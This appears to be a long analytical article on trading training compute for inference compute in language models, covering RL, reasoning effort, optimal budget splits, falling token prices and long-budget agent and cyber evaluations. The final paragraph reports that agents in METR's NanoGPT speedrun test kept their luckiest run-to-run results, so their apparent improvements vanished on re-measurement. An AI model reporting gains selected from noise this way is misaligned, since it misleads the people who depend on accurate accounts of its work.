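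RL may explain part of the difference in tokens. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run included every question once, the group with more training used about 560 tokens per question and the other group used about 8,100. An ordinary chain of thought typically takes about 560 tokens, while 8,100 is typical of a model trained with RL to reason at length. The comparison may therefore be mainly between large models without much reasoning training and smaller models with it. Total training compute includes RL but doesn't measure its effect, so neither 1.16 nor 0.66 should replace Ord's r of 0.5 for RL compute.

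Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by release date. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they reached their highest score at a larger token count than older models did. Scores still levelled off in every release period, and the slope of score against the logarithm of tokens showed no consistent trend.

Each curve joins the scores of different models, so its levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that any single model had stopped gaining from more tokens. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. A weak model may therefore use many tokens because the problems are too hard for it. That would flatten the curve even if every model on it would score higher with a larger token budget.

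### Two models from one developer

Comparing models that one company released together avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the same day in August 2025. They have similar architectures and were trained with the same kind of RL. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and training the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. Epoch AI's estimates put the ratio at nine. The larger model has 5.6 times the parameters but needs only about 1.4 times the computation per token, because each token passes through only part of either network.

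Users can set both models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes the average length of the chain of thought. HealthBench, in the last row, tests how well models respond in conversations about health.

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high | 120b, low | Gain from training ÷ gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 56.3 | 0.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 0.45 |
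| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 0.70 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 6.0 |

The last column is the larger model's lead at low effort divided by the smaller model's gain from low to high effort. It would roughly equal r if high effort took nine times as much compute as low effort, matching the ratio in training. The actual increase in length varies by task, so these are not precise exchange rates, but that variation is far too small to explain the differences between tasks. On AIME, the smaller model at medium effort beats the larger one at low effort by more than 20 points, while on HealthBench it doesn't match the larger model's low-effort score at any setting.

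OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker results on GPQA and other knowledge-heavy tests to its size. Longer reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned, though it helps the model use the ones it has. For tasks that depend on knowledge, a value of r from competition mathematics would therefore greatly overestimate how easily inference compute can replace training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model gained from extra tokens. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent, the smaller model gained more. Training compute therefore changes b as well as the starting score. The 5.15 figure is less reliable, because each slope comes from two points, and dividing by a slope close to zero gives a large ratio even if the larger model gains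 little.

The larger model tended to have the steeper slope on harder tests, which suggests that inference replaces training least effectively on such tasks. If the smaller model gains little from each extra token, it needs a great many to catch up. Ruiloba Portilla instead concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on these tasks.

More reasoning effort can lower accuracy. In *MemoReason* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 90.8% of factual reasoning questions correctly at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high. Between medium and high effort, b was negative, so extra inference couldn't replace any training.

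### What reasoning training was worth

One way to study the effect of RL is to compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. Anson Ho and Arden Berg did this in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. They fitted an S-curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute a model would need to match o1, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute.

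The estimate for o1 at high effort on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three mathematics and science tests, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, a very small increase for the improvement. However, about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no gain, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken.

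o1 had more RL than GPT-4o and also thought for longer, so the factor of 10 is not an exchange rate between the two. To separate the two effects, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. They attributed about half the gain to training, because that half appeared without extended thinking.

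If the halves are equal in orders of magnitude, each is worth about as much as tripling pre-training compute. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by 10 to 20, so 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced about half an order of magnitude of pre-training compute. That gives an r of 2 to 2.6 for pre-training compute, at or above the top of Forethought's range.

Even without extended thinking, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, so part of the half of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord corrected for this by drawing a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths and measuring how far Sonnet 3.6 fell below it. That distance is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest came from using more tokens.

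| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's. The gain was 28 points over 1.48 orders of magnitude of tokens, or 19 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, the 6 points from RL at equal length are equivalent to 0.32 orders of magnitude, so the RL saved about half the tokens.

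The straight line is least reliable on Mock AIME, a practice version of the competition, because Sonnet 3.6 scored close to zero, where the true curve should flatten. Ord reports that with an S-curve, the estimated gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from more tokens. If Sonnet 3.7 also had a better base model than Sonnet 3.6, some of the gain at equal length came from the base model, and the part due to RL was even smaller. The same problem would affect a similar analysis of successive reasoning models, as it did with o1 and o3.

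The line comes entirely from Sonnet 3.7, so the split doesn't show that Sonnet 3.6 could have gained 28 points by writing 30 times more.

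## What the trade-off does to the cost of deployment

The exchange rate compares the compute used to train a model with the compute it uses on a single question. Under the simplest assumptions, the best share of a company's compute to put into training is the same for any number of questions, even though the company trains the model once and may answer billions of questions with it.

### The best split of a budget

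Suppose a company expects M questions and has B operations to spend in total:

T + M · I = B

As before, the score is a · log10(T) + b · log10(I) plus a constant. Moving a little compute from inference to training raises the score in proportion to a/T and lowers it in proportion to b/(M · I). At the best split the two effects cancel, so

T / (M · I) = a / b = r

Training should therefore get r/(1 + r) of the budget. This is 54% with the rate of r = 1.18 that Jones measured in Hex, and one third with Ord's estimate of r = 0.5 for RL.

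With a budget of 300 units and an r of 0.5, training gets 100 units and inference 200, whether the company expects a thousand questions or a million. With a million, each question gets a thousandth as much inference compute. To keep the score constant as traffic grows, the company has to increase both parts of the budget, and training compute rises in proportion to M^(1/(1+r)), where M is the number of questions. At an r of 0.5, ten times as many questions justify 4.6 times as much training compute, and the company can use about half as much inference compute on each question.

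The split between training and inference compute doesn't have to be very accurate. A company that gave training one third of its compute when r was really 1.18 would need only about 10% more compute than with the best split to get the same score.

Epoch AI derives the same rule by minimizing the total compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In its example, a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) for training and 100 for inference. If r is 1, using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference to a tenth, and the total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, as they are here.

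Epoch AI concludes that companies should spend comparable amounts on training and inference. The best amounts would differ more than tenfold only if the exchange rate r were below 0.1 or above 10, and the techniques in Villalobos and Atkinson's survey have rates much closer to 1. Publicly available numbers seemed consistent with this conclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion, because each training token needs three times as many operations as a generated one.

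That agreement is weak evidence, since it compares a year of OpenAI's total traffic with one typical training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which the formula leaves out. The rule also fails if there are no more ways to trade one kind of compute for the other. A company that has already used every known method of saving inference compute may still spend most of its budget on inference.

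### Increasing returns to compute

In a later article, Epoch AI uses the exchange rate to explain why larger AI companies might get more out of each chip. It assumes that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, and that ten times more training replaces 10^c times more inference, so c is another name for r. The amount of work is then proportional to

I_total · T^c

where I_total is the inference compute for all copies together. Doubling both training and inference multiplies output by 2^(1+c). This is a fourfold increase if c is 1 and a 2.8-fold increase if c is 0.5. Epoch AI calls the underlying property "train once, deploy many", because every copy benefits from the same training run.

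For a fixed total of compute, the product is largest when T/I_total equals c, which is the same split as before. In the first model, more inference compute gives better answers to a fixed number of questions, with diminishing returns, whereas in the second it gives more work of the same quality, with no diminishing returns. Epoch AI points out that training can replace inference only over a few orders of magnitude, but increasing returns require the trade-off to hold only while training and inference stay within a certain ratio of each other. The increasing returns end when further training no longer improves performance on the task.

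### When the company has already paid for pre-training

Both calculations treat training as one quantity, but a company deciding how much RL to do usually has a finished base model. The money for that model is already spent, so it doesn't affect the decision. The rule then applies to the remaining budget, with r measured for RL compute rather than for all training compute. If r is 0.5, one third of that budget should go to RL and two thirds to inference, even if pre-training cost far more than both.

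A company planning pre-training, RL and inference together from the start would divide its compute in proportion to their three slopes. Ord assumes an r of 1.5 for pre-training, so the proportions are 1.5 to 0.5 to 1, which gives pre-training half the compute, RL a sixth and inference a third. RL would then be 25% of training compute, within the range of 20% to 28% that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found best for small chess models. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that pre-training doesn't change the returns to RL, and the chess experiments showed that it does.

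### Break-even volume

A company often has to choose between two specific options rather than an ideal split. Extra training pays for itself after

M* = extra training compute / inference compute saved per question

questions. Bhatnagar measured both quantities for the image generators in the N* experiments. One image took 1.75 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, with or without RL. The practical selector added 0.04 seconds per image, so choosing the best of 16 took 28.7 seconds, or 16.4 times as long as one image from the RL-trained model. For 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training,

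M* = 3,600 · 1,000 / (28.7 − 1.75) ≈ 134,000 prompts

A service that receives one prompt per second would reach this number in about a day and a half, while a designer who enters 100 prompts a day would need more than three and a half years.

The actual RL run took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code, which raises the break-even volume to 267,000 prompts. A newer RL method reaches a similar GenEval score after about 90 GPU-hours on faster H100 chips. Even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, the newer method would break even after about 36,000 prompts. Improvements in RL methods can therefore change the break-even volume more than the choice of N does.

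Best-of-16 was still less accurate than one image from the RL model, so these figures understate the advantage of RL on prompts like those in the test. To match the RL model's accuracy, the base model needed 7.5 images and a perfect selector. No selector is both perfect and as fast as the practical one, but if one existed, the inference savings from RL would offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 308,000 prompts.

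The same formula works with r. Multiplying training compute by x reduces the inference compute per question from I to I · x^−r, so

M* = (x − 1) · T / (I · (1 − x^−r))

The table gives the break-even volume as a multiple of T/I, the number of questions at which total inference compute equals the compute used for the original training.

| r | Doubling training | Ten times more training |
|---|---|---|
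| 0.18 | 8.5 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 1.18 | 1.8 | 9.6 |

The first row uses the rate calculated earlier for an RL run that has made 90% of its possible gain, and it overstates the benefit of a full tenfold increase.

In Ord's illustration, RL compute grew from about 1% of pre-training compute for o1 to 10% for o3. With an r of 0.5, that increase saves as much inference compute as it adds in training once o1 would have used 13 times its own RL compute on inference, which is only 13% of the pre-training compute. If RL compute already matches pre-training compute, as xAI suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase reaches that point only once the model would otherwise have used 13 times its pre-training compute on inference.

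### Small models trained for many samples

So far, model size has been either fixed or irrelevant. But a smaller model uses less compute for every token it generates, so a developer who expects to draw many samples has a reason to choose a smaller model before pre-training begins. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (April 2026) presents the Train-to-Test scaling laws, which a developer can use to choose model size, amount of training data and number of samples together.

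They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how pre-training loss depends on a model's parameters, N, and training tokens, D. The researchers add a term for the number of samples, k:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters, data and samples, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. For k above 1, "loss" means the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of the k samples is correct. Training may use at most 6ND operations, and inference at most 2Nk per token position across all k samples.

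With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can draw twice as many samples. Putting k = C_inf/(2N) into the last term, where C_inf is the inference budget, gives

G · (2N/C_inf)^γ

which grows with N. A larger model therefore lowers the second term of the loss and raises the last one. The best N is smaller than under the Chinchilla law, where the last term is constant. With the training budget also fixed, a smaller model can train on more tokens, which is called overtraining.

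The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They also fitted a version that predicts pass@k directly, using a Beta distribution for question difficulty. According to both versions, models should be trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter.

The researchers trained 21 overtrained models to check that the recommendation didn't depend on extrapolating the formula. When fitted only to the other 85 models, the first version of the formula predicted the new models' results with a relative error of 2.8%, and the second with 8.4%. Both were somewhat too optimistic. The next table compares the best overtrained model with the best model trained in the usual way, at the same training and inference budgets.

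| Test | Overtrained | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.14% | 0.07% |

On LAMBADA, the overtrained model had 37 million parameters and the other had 455 million. Given the two budgets, the smaller model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and generated 27 samples, while the larger one trained on about 21 and generated two. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests, but the ARC-Easy scores are too low for the difference there to mean much.

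Overtrained models kept a smaller advantage after fine-tuning. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% after training on the answers alone, and the best conventional one scored 57.6%. The researchers did not test RL. In other work, overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, which could make RL less effective, but in the chess experiments RL produced larger gains in models pre-trained on more tokens.

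The largest model in Train-to-Test was hundreds of times smaller than many commercial ones, and the paper's predictions for 10^25 operations of training go almost 400,000 times beyond its largest training budget. Commercial developers had already begun training small models on more data for other reasons. Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 857 per parameter, because a small model makes every answer cheaper. Train-to-Test adds that repeated sampling strengthens the case for this approach, provided the correct sample can be identified.

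### Ord's case that inference costs will last

Ord argues that the move to reasoning models shifted costs from training to use. RL raised the total cost of training the first reasoning models by only about 1%, but most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. Companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them. The cost of training is spread over more questions as more people use the model, but the extra inference has to be paid for on every question.

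The factor of 30 comes from long answers to hard mathematics problems, and users don't need that much thinking for every question. Even so, the optimal-split rule shows how far the first reasoning models were from an efficient balance. Suppose that pre-training used 100 units of compute, RL used 1, and inference over the model's lifetime grew from 100 units to 3,000. With an r of 0.5, increasing RL to about 131 units and reducing inference to 262 minimizes total compute for the same performance. The total falls from 3,101 units to 493.

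On these assumptions, companies had a strong reason to increase RL until it was about as large as pre-training. Ord expects that RL can no longer grow with little extra compute after roughly that point. Increasing RL tenfold, from 131 units to 1,310, would take 1,179 more units and save only 179 units of inference. A company with ten times the traffic could justify about 608 units of RL, so the stopping point depends on how widely people use the model. The calculation also assumes that the rate from OpenAI's charts holds across two orders of magnitude of RL, and a higher r would justify more RL.

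Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require ever more reasoning tokens, which he thinks give a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. The claim about intelligence is debatable, because some RL reduces the number of tokens a model needs for the same problem. But his point about cost depends only on whether companies keep getting their best results by using more inference compute.

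### Epoch AI's case that they won't

Epoch AI agrees that a newly possible task can be expensive and that serving more users doesn't spread the inference cost. But it objects that the cost of the same task soon falls, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If building a complicated web interface cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it, a tenfold annual decline would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

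Epoch AI gives several reasons for the decline. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, a method called distillation. Better software and chips reduce the cost of each token, and training can make reasoning more concise. Anthropic, for example, substantially shortened its models' reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Epoch AI's main example compares o4-mini with GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath. The tokens needed fell from 43 million to 5 million, but the cost fell only about threefold. The cost reduction took eight months, and the same pace over a full year would cut the cost fivefold, which is the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

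Epoch AI also thinks the decline might slow. A model below a certain size may be unable to act as a capable general agent, however well its developers distil a larger model into it. Distilled models seem more brittle in use than their benchmark scores suggest, so the measured decline may be faster than the real one.

### Why estimates of the price decline differ

Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to more than sixtyfold a year. Much of the difference comes from how each study defines price. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also used the cost of running whole benchmarks, so both include the effect of answer length.

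In an earlier study, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score. A model that costs half as much per token but generates four times as many tokens would look cheaper by this measure, although each answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also used posted prices per token, but estimated how they changed across the models on sale after adjusting for quality. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* measured the cost of reaching a given score on two programming benchmarks.

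| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence* | A token of constant quality | 1.7x |
| *The Price of Progress* | A fixed benchmark score | 5–10x |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to a fixed score | 13x |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | A token at GPT-4's level on science questions | 40x |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | A fixed score on hard programming tasks | about 64x |

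The rate of decline also depends on the starting level. In Epoch AI's earlier study, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score, and the fastest declines were the most recent. The programming estimate includes GPT-4's score from June 2023, which at first cost about $0.60 per task to reach and later cost $0.0014 with a small open model. Rates this high reflect how quickly small models caught up with an old and expensive one on particular tasks, so they are a poor guide to the cost of new abilities.

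Prices can fall even faster in individual cases. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that a model from OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 per question less than 18 months later. The price fell roughly 80-fold a year, compared with Roodman's average of 13-fold.

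*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Luna at $6 per million output tokens, so $0.0004 pays for at most 67 of them. Luna must therefore have answered with almost no written reasoning, which suggests that some of the decline in cost came from training replacing inference.

This complicates Epoch AI's reply to Ord. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of open models that attributes about a threefold annual decline in price to better algorithms and a 1.3-fold decline to better hardware. Raw prices fall faster, partly because developers train more to reduce inference compute, through distillation and overtraining. Part of the price decline at a fixed score is therefore a shift of cost from inference to training along the equal-performance curve.

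A rapid decline in prices also makes extra training harder to justify. Suppose that traffic is constant and the saving per question shrinks 13-fold a year as cheaper models arrive. Total future savings then equal 1/ln(13) years, or less than five months, of savings at today's rate. Extra training that would take longer than this to pay for itself at today's rate will never do so. If the number of questions grows tenfold a year, however, the limit rises to almost four years. The break-even volume is therefore most useful together with a forecast of how long the model will stay in use.

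### Penalties on thinking time

Developers can also reduce inference costs by discouraging long answers during RL. Meta penalized thinking time when training Muse Spark, which led the model to solve problems with far fewer tokens for part of the run.

The logarithmic curve gives a rough idea of how such a penalty works. If thinking raises the score by b · log10(I) and each token carries a penalty of λ, the difference is largest at

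I = b / (λ · ln 10)

With a b of 30 points and a penalty λ of one point per thousand tokens, the best length is about 13,000 tokens. Doubling the penalty halves the length and lowers the score by 9 points. A developer can therefore use λ to account for the cost of inference, and set it higher for a model that will serve many people.

The formula assumes that the curve is fixed. Muse Spark's shorter answers seem to have come partly from more efficient reasoning, which shifts the curve to the left and saves tokens without lowering the score. Shorter answers also reduce the compute needed for the rest of the RL run, since much of it goes into generating answers.

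Reducing the thinking time of a finished model is simpler but usually makes it perform somewhat worse. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic lowered a default thinking setting in its coding tool Claude Code in early 2026. The company later told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster during peak hours. Both changes reduce demand on its chips without new training.

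### Capacity, token use and prices in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reported that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second running the open model Kimi K2.6. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, based partly on usage by software engineers at large companies. These ranges are too wide to show whether a shortage had already begun, but the growth rates suggest that one would come if they continued.

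The range for capacity comes from the length of the text the model has to process. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 16 times as much input (128,000 tokens), capacity fell 40-fold, to 500 million. For each new token, the chips have to read stored data about all the earlier text, and with long texts this takes more time than the arithmetic.

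An agent that works through a long task costs more per token than a chatbot giving a short answer. A model that thinks for ten times as many tokens may need more than ten times the chip time, so an exchange rate in tokens understates the cost of replacing training with inference.

Newer figures suggest somewhat faster growth in supply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while the arithmetic capacity of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. The other 1.8-fold came from getting more tokens out of the same computing power. Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the tenfold growth in demand that Epoch AI estimated in May. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including training, in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year.

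Prices per token have fallen. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks available for both. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that token use among customers of the payments company Ramp rose 11.1-fold. Their spending rose 4.7-fold, even though the average price they paid per token fell by more than half.

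From October to November 2026, paid token use rose 79% and the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). These figures cover only one month, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models whose own prices haven't changed. Chip rental prices rose over the same month. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes token and chip rental prices moving in opposite directions over the year. Falling token prices therefore don't mean that compute became cheaper. If rents keep rising, a company has more reason to spend compute on training now so that it needs less for inference later.

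These figures help settle the dispute between Ord and Epoch AI, because they measure different costs. *The Price of Progress* finds that a fixed level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold. Epoch AI is right that the high cost of a given task is temporary, but Ord is also right that a company offering the best available performance keeps facing high inference costs, because it moves on to harder tasks and longer answers.

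The optimal-split rule makes a similar prediction. If an inference operation costs p times as much as a training operation, the budget becomes T + p · M · I, and the best ratio of training spending to inference spending is still r. When inference gets cheaper, the company uses more of it on each question, and inference's share of the budget stays the same. If r is 0.5, that share is two thirds of everything spent after pre-training.

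## Gains in capability after a model is released

A developer fixes a model's training compute before releasing it, but users can keep raising its inference compute. Giving the model more tokens or more attempts than the developer tried moves it further along its inference curve, whose slope is b in the formula r = a/b. Capability can therefore improve months after release without any change to the model.

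### More samples from the same model

Ranking 1,000 answers and using the top one, instead of generating a single answer, raised o1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74% to 93%, cutting errors by about three quarters. Extra samples helped much less on other tests. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond with one answer per question and 78.0% with a vote among 64. On the biology questions, the vote did slightly worse than a single answer.

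Voting could not make up for missing RL either. Voting over 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, from 9.3% to 13.4%, while an early version of o1 scored 44.6% with one answer.

OpenAI also trained a variant of o1 for programming contests and gave it the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a competition for school students. The rules allowed 50 submissions for each of six problems. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 using the public test cases, others that the model had written, and a learned scorer. It earned 213 points, whereas choosing the 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

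Submitting 10,000 programs instead of 50 random ones gained 206 points, or about 90 points for each tenfold increase in programs. The olympiad's own grader selected among them perfectly. A programmer with a complete set of tests could get the same benefit, but not one who has to guess which program is right.

Research problems can justify much larger budgets. One of OpenAI's internal models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) then ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute to see how often they succeeded. An open problem needs only one correct proof, so the compute can still be worthwhile at a low success rate if mathematicians can check the result.

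### Larger token budgets for agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and its token budget covers everything it reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested the effect of raising this budget far above the usual level. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

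They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Whenever the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved.

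The table compares the highest budget in common use with the one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many subjects, TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains real software problems. The last column shows the gain per order of magnitude between the two budgets.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
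|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little left to gain. TerminalBench gained little mostly because its usual budget was already close to the larger one. Its scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed with a 600-fold increase. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly from model to model.

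These gains are probably larger than most users would see. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not tell which. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model learned whether its answer was right and 9 when it didn't.

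The way the curves were drawn may also exaggerate the gains. McFadyen and colleagues read the score at a small budget from the early part of a long attempt. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, notes that this score matches that of a separate short attempt only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its expected budget. An agent told it has a million tokens may give a quick answer at a point where one told it has ten million would still be exploring. The true score at the smaller budget would then be higher than the curve indicates.

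The newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task and found that most of the progress came from solving new tasks and solving them more reliably. Token savings on already solvable tasks were smaller and less consistent. If training only reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a given score, an older model could match a newer one by using more tokens. But the exchange rate can't be measured on tasks that the older model never solves at any tested budget, as with AlphaProof's early snapshots.

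### Longer tasks in cybersecurity

Some of the largest measured gains have been in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Until late 2025, agents tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens rarely helped. Newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

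A longer exercise called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

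AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures such gains by a model's time horizon, the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on the shorter cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The best models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the horizon of the leading models, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A sixfold longer horizon is 2.6 doublings, so giving a released model 20 times as many tokens was worth about as much as waiting a year for new models.

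The 14-hour figure is less reliable because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Since the model can solve even the longest tasks, the set can't measure how much more it could do with a larger token budget.

Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task grew in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, 20 times the budget would therefore lengthen their time horizon at least 20-fold. The measured increase was six- or sevenfold, so agents must also fail on long tasks for other reasons.

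A large inference bill may reflect a large task rather than heavy use of inference for that task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on a given task from attempting a bigger one. For example, in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing just one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, that is $12,000 to $102,000, so the model's run cost at most about 2% as much as a person's work.

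Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and the same model would have failed under such a limit. The model may have seen the original program during pre-training, though Epoch AI found that memorisation did not dominate the results.

### Where larger budgets stop helping

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) describes a test in which more spending eventually produced very little improvement. METR had several models try to improve on a March 2026 record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest possible time, and spent more than $10,000 in total. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the improvement vanished when METR measured their final programs again. Training times vary a little from run to run, and the agents had been keeping the luckiest results.

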